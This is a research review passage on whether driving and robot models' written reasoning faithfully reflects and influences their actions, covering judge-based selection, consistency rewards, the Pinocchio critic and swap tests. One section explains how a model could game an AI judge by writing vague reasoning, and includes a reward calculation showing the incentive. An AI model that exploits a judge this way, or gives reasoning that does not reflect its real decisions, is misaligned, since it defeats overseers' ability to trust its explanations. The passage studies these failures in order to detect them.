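With a perfect simulator and judge, this robot picks up the soup 97% of the time when the plan calls for soup, and almost always picks up the cream cheese when the plan calls for cream cheese. Swapping the plan would change the action, because the plan determines which sequence runs.

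The plan's words have this effect through GPT-4o's interpretation of them, so the plan explains the behaviour of the whole system, including the judge. Removing the judge's check to save time might also remove most of the plan's influence. A researcher could test this by giving one plan to the robot model and a different one to the judge. Wu and colleagues measured task success, which doesn't separate the plan's influence through the robot model from its influence through the judge.

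The method can only choose among the sequences the model proposes. If 1% of them pick up the soup, ten samples include one that does only about 10% of the time. After training on the smallest dataset, the robot succeeded at new combinations of skills 16% of the time with the check and 18% without it, though this suite had only two tasks.

The simulator's predictions were essentially exact because the robot's "real" environment was the same simulation. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either would make mistakes. The robot also had up to ten tries at each step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tries rather than from the words. Asking GPT-4o which sequence made the most progress towards the user's overall request would show how much the written plan adds.

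Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and that it did worse when objects hid one another. GPT-4o is also shown only the start and the end, so the plan doesn't control what the robot does in between. For example, a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the soup could still pass.

### Rewarding agreement during training

Unlike selection, training for agreement adds no work each time the robot plans. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of its two driving models described earlier, presents a simple reward for agreement. A program converts the planned path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the written reasoning. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't find a recognised driving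 decision in the text.

NVIDIA combined this with a reward for text quality, based on a language model's grade of the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference. The experiment used a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Text quality | Consistency | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Text quality rewarded | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
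| Text quality and consistency rewarded | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the text made it more plausible to the grader, but it matched the driving less often. A developer who looked only at the grades would have missed this decline. Adding the consistency reward corrected the problem and also brought the path closer to the human driver's.

NVIDIA introduced the reward to ensure that the driving "faithfully follows its reasoning". The rise from 0.53 to 0.85 doesn't establish this, because the program gives 1 whether the model learns to steer according to what it has written or learns to write text that predicts where it was going to steer anyway.

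### A critic for five links

In their driving study, Foutter and colleagues make a more ambitious attempt to train for faithfulness. They distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful.

Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, to see whether its text and its driving improved together. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version's sideways error fell most reliably where its text was better. But it also fell where both texts were similar and wrong about the scene, and even where the earlier text was better.

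Foutter and colleagues call the connection "inconclusive", which seems right. The 200 scenes were split among six categories, so some comparisons used few scenes. The study also doesn't test whether the text influences the path. A model could become better at steering without any change in how closely it follows its text.

They then built a critic, called Pinocchio, that checks a chain of reasoning at five links:

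1. The description of the scene fits the camera image.
2. The justification for the manoeuvre follows from the description.
3. The decision, such as "yield" or "turn right", follows from the justification.
4. The planned path carries out the decision.
5. The planned path also does what the justification says.

The last link closes a loophole in which a model could justify slowing down, choose a decision that doesn't mention speed, and then accelerate. Its path would fit the decision but contradict the justification.

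Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 examples to train the critic. Some were ordinary annotations or the driving model's own output, and others contained deliberate mismatches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent, and the critic, a smaller model, learned to reproduce its labels. On 250 examples held back from training, the critic's accuracy was 87%, averaged equally over consistent and inconsistent cases. Its accuracy was lowest on the second link, at 78%.

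Four people separately labelled 100 examples to check Gemini. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link. On four links, its agreement with individual people was within the range of their agreement with one another. The exception was again the second link. The paper formally defines this link as connecting the justification to the written description, but Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the image and ignore the description. A justification that contradicted the description could therefore pass.

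During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned a reward for a path close to the human driver's, another for using the required format, and a third from the critic:

reward from the critic = log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅

Each P is the critic's estimated probability that a link is consistent. The logarithms heavily penalise a single bad link. If the critic assigns 95% to four links and 5% to one, the sum is −3.2, which is worse than the −2.6 for five links at 60% each.

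Foutter and colleagues trained the model on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table shows how often Gemini judged each of the five links consistent, and how often it judged all five consistent at once. The model in the third row was rewarded when another AI model judged its output close to a reference.

| Reward | Path error | All links | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
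|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to reference | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Path error and critic | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The critic raised overall consistency from 43.4% to 61.4%, but path error was about 4% higher than with a reward based on path error alone. The critic beat the reference-based reward by only 3.9 percentage points, and this gain came from the two links that involve the path. The rewards ranked in the same order on American roads.

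Consistency also rose by almost 16 points when the reward ignored the text. Most of this gain came from links 4 and 5, probably because the model had learned to write text that described what human drivers did, so its path fitted the text more often as it moved closer to theirs. This could happen without the text affecting the path at all, so a rising consistency score is weak evidence that the text has started to influence the path.

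### What a perfect score would prove

Foutter and colleagues argue that a model must be fully consistent to meet the strict causal condition described earlier, in which the scene can affect the path only through the text. The argument assumes a judge that never makes mistakes. If a model meets the condition, its justification depends only on its description, its decision only on its justification, and its path only on its decision. They conclude that each step must therefore fit the one before. The path must also fit the justification, because the decision passes on everything relevant. A model that fails any of the five links therefore cannot meet the condition.

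Text that is consistent with a model's actions may still be unfaithful, because the model can write it without using it to choose those actions. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that checking for consistency can filter out some unfaithful text but cannot verify the computation behind the text.

Even the first half of the argument assumes, without proving it, that a step follows sensibly from the one it depends on. A car that always steered left after writing "right", because its words had drifted in meaning, would depend completely on its text and still fail link 4. Consistency is therefore necessary only if a faithful explanation must also use words with their ordinary meanings.

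A different problem is that the overall score combines mistakes about the road with mismatches between words and actions, because link 1 checks whether the description is true. If a car writes that a pedestrian is crossing when nobody is there, and brakes because of what it has written, the text correctly explains the braking but fails link 1. Links 3 to 5 better measure whether the words fit the driving, though they can't show that the words influenced it either.

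#### High agreement without influence

AutoVLA usually steered as it said it would, but it responded weakly to changes in the meaning of its text. At least one other driving model shows the same combination. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), texts that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene led to nearly identical paths whenever the model also had camera images or a record of its recent motion.

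Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, measured both properties in a driving simulator. They first checked whether each model's text and path agreed on speeding up, slowing down or keeping the same speed. ORION had the highest agreement overall, between 74% and 100% depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5 often scored lower and fell to 13% in one case where a stopped car blocked the road.

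They then replaced ORION's text throughout a drive on an empty road with a text that had accompanied braking. This shortened the distance the model planned to travel in the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres. So ORION's text influenced its driving, but not through its meaning.

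Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plans in the direction the text implied. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these effects may be larger than they would be on real roads, because the Alpamayo models were trained on real driving and the simulated images were unlike their training data.

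Alpamayo-1.5's low agreement was partly due to timing. The car braked early and slowed to a crawl well before the obstacle, but its text kept calling for braking. The scoring counted this as a mismatch because the car was no longer slowing down. A consistency score can therefore penalise a model that has already carried out the action its text describes.

### The test with invented hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, where a model can't just repeat a familiar manoeuvre. For 66 German scenes, they had Gemini add a hazard to each camera image, such as a fire, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's text and path for the edited image with those for the original. The strictest measure counted a success only when the text and path both responded to the hazard and agreed with each other.

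The model trained with the critic succeeded in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three), which Foutter and colleagues report as a 1.6-fold improvement. If the two models were equally good, eight successes would split five to three or more unevenly about 73% of the time, so the result is no real evidence that training for consistency helped.

When text and path were scored separately, the critic-trained model's path was a proper response to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), while its text clearly identified the hazard and a suitable response in 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, then, the path was a proper response but the text didn't clearly give the hazard as the reason. Some of these path changes may be accidental, because a model's path can vary between runs. But if most were real responses, the hazard affected the path in a way the text didn't report, even after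 training to make words and actions agree.

### How a model could satisfy the judge with vaguer text

In this study, Gemini wrote the reasoning that the driving model first learned to imitate, labelled the critic's training data, added the hazards and gave the final scores. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of mismatch between reasoning and actions, the critic will probably learn to accept it too. The driving model can then learn to produce that mismatch, and Gemini will score the result as an improvement.

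The comparison with human annotators only partly answers this concern. People and Gemini agreed well on the 100 examples, but those examples date from before the critic shaped the driving model's text. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a reward, including text that the judge wrongly scores highly. People would need to score text from the finished models, without knowing which model wrote it, to show how much of the rise to 61.4% is real.

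Vague text is the most obvious way to exploit the judge. Gemini's instructions are to accept the fifth link if the justification "is vague and makes no specific kinematic claim". This is fair when scoring a single text, since a sentence that makes no claim about speed can't contradict the car's speed. But when the score is a training target, the rule makes it safer for a model to write sentences like "The car adapts to conditions ahead", which fits almost any path.

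A simplified calculation shows the incentive. Suppose a specific text matches the path 70% of the time, and the critic gives the link a probability of 0.95 when it matches and 0.05 when it doesn't. The average reward from that link is

0.7 × log 0.95 + 0.3 × log 0.05 ≈ −0.93

If the critic scores a vague text 0.90 every time, the reward for that text is log 0.90 ≈ −0.11. The model gets a higher reward for being vague, even though a passenger learns less from the text.

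Some parts of the design discourage vague text. The decision must come from a fixed list, so at least that step names a manoeuvre, and the published examples from the critic-trained model mention particular hazards. There is no evidence that the model's text became vaguer, but Foutter and colleagues didn't measure how specific it was. NVIDIA's rule protects better against vagueness because text without a recognisable decision scores zero. A model could still choose the safest recognised decisions, such as staying in its lane, and say little else.

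Developers can detect vague text by having the judge compare it with paths from other scenes. A specific text should fit its own path and few others. For example, training might raise agreement with the model's own path from 60% to 80%, but raise agreement with unrelated paths from 20% to 60%. The consistency score would improve, but the text would be less useful for telling paths apart.

### Swap tests before and after training

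To find out whether training made the words more influential or just easier to match, a researcher can run the same swap test on the model before and after training. The scenes should allow more than one safe manoeuvre. The test needs two kinds of replacement text:

1. The researcher writes a pair of specific texts for each scene, such as "slow down and let the van merge" and "keep your speed and stay ahead of the van". Both versions of the model receive both texts.
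2. Each version also receives text that it wrote itself for a scene with a different manoeuvre.

In both cases, the researcher measures how far the path moves in the direction the new text calls for and subtracts the effect of a paraphrase. If the consistency score has risen, the two results help explain why.

| Effect of the researcher's texts | Effect of the model's own texts | Likely reason for the higher score |
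|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The path follows the words more closely |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The words predict the path better |
| Unchanged | Falls | The words have become vaguer |

The researcher's texts stay the same throughout, so they show whether the model has become more responsive to meaning. Swapping the model's own texts tests whether it still writes specifically enough for there to be something to respond to, since replacing one vague sentence with another would barely change its actions, even if it follows specific text well.

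Foutter and colleagues did try using swaps as a reward. In that version, the model earned more if its path was more probable after its own text than after texts for other manoeuvres:

reward = tanh(10 × [p(a | o, z) − the average of p(a | o, z̃)])

*z* is the model's own text, z̃ is each of five replacements, and *p* is the average probability of the points on the path. The tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. This reward comes much closer to rewarding the text's influence on the path than asking a judge whether the two match. Yet the model's overall consistency was 43.9%, hardly different from the 43.4% for rewarding path error alone. Either the reward didn't increase the text's influence, or the consistency score didn't capture the increase. A separate swap test on the trained model would show which explanation is right.

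The nearest existing comparison is between NVIDIA's two released models. Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing the text had an effect three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA had trained further with reinforcement learning to improve agreement. They attribute the stronger effect to this training, and Manalu and colleagues describe it as the only difference between the models. But Nguyen and colleagues also report that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger underlying language model and more training data, either of which might make it respond better to text.

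The result is still encouraging because it suggests that training for agreement can make words more influential as well as more consistent with actions. NVIDIA's smaller experiment allows a cleaner check, because two of its models differed only in whether training included the consistency reward. The consistency score was 0.53 without the reward and 0.85 with it. Running the same swap test on both models would show how much of that increase came from the words influencing the car's actions.
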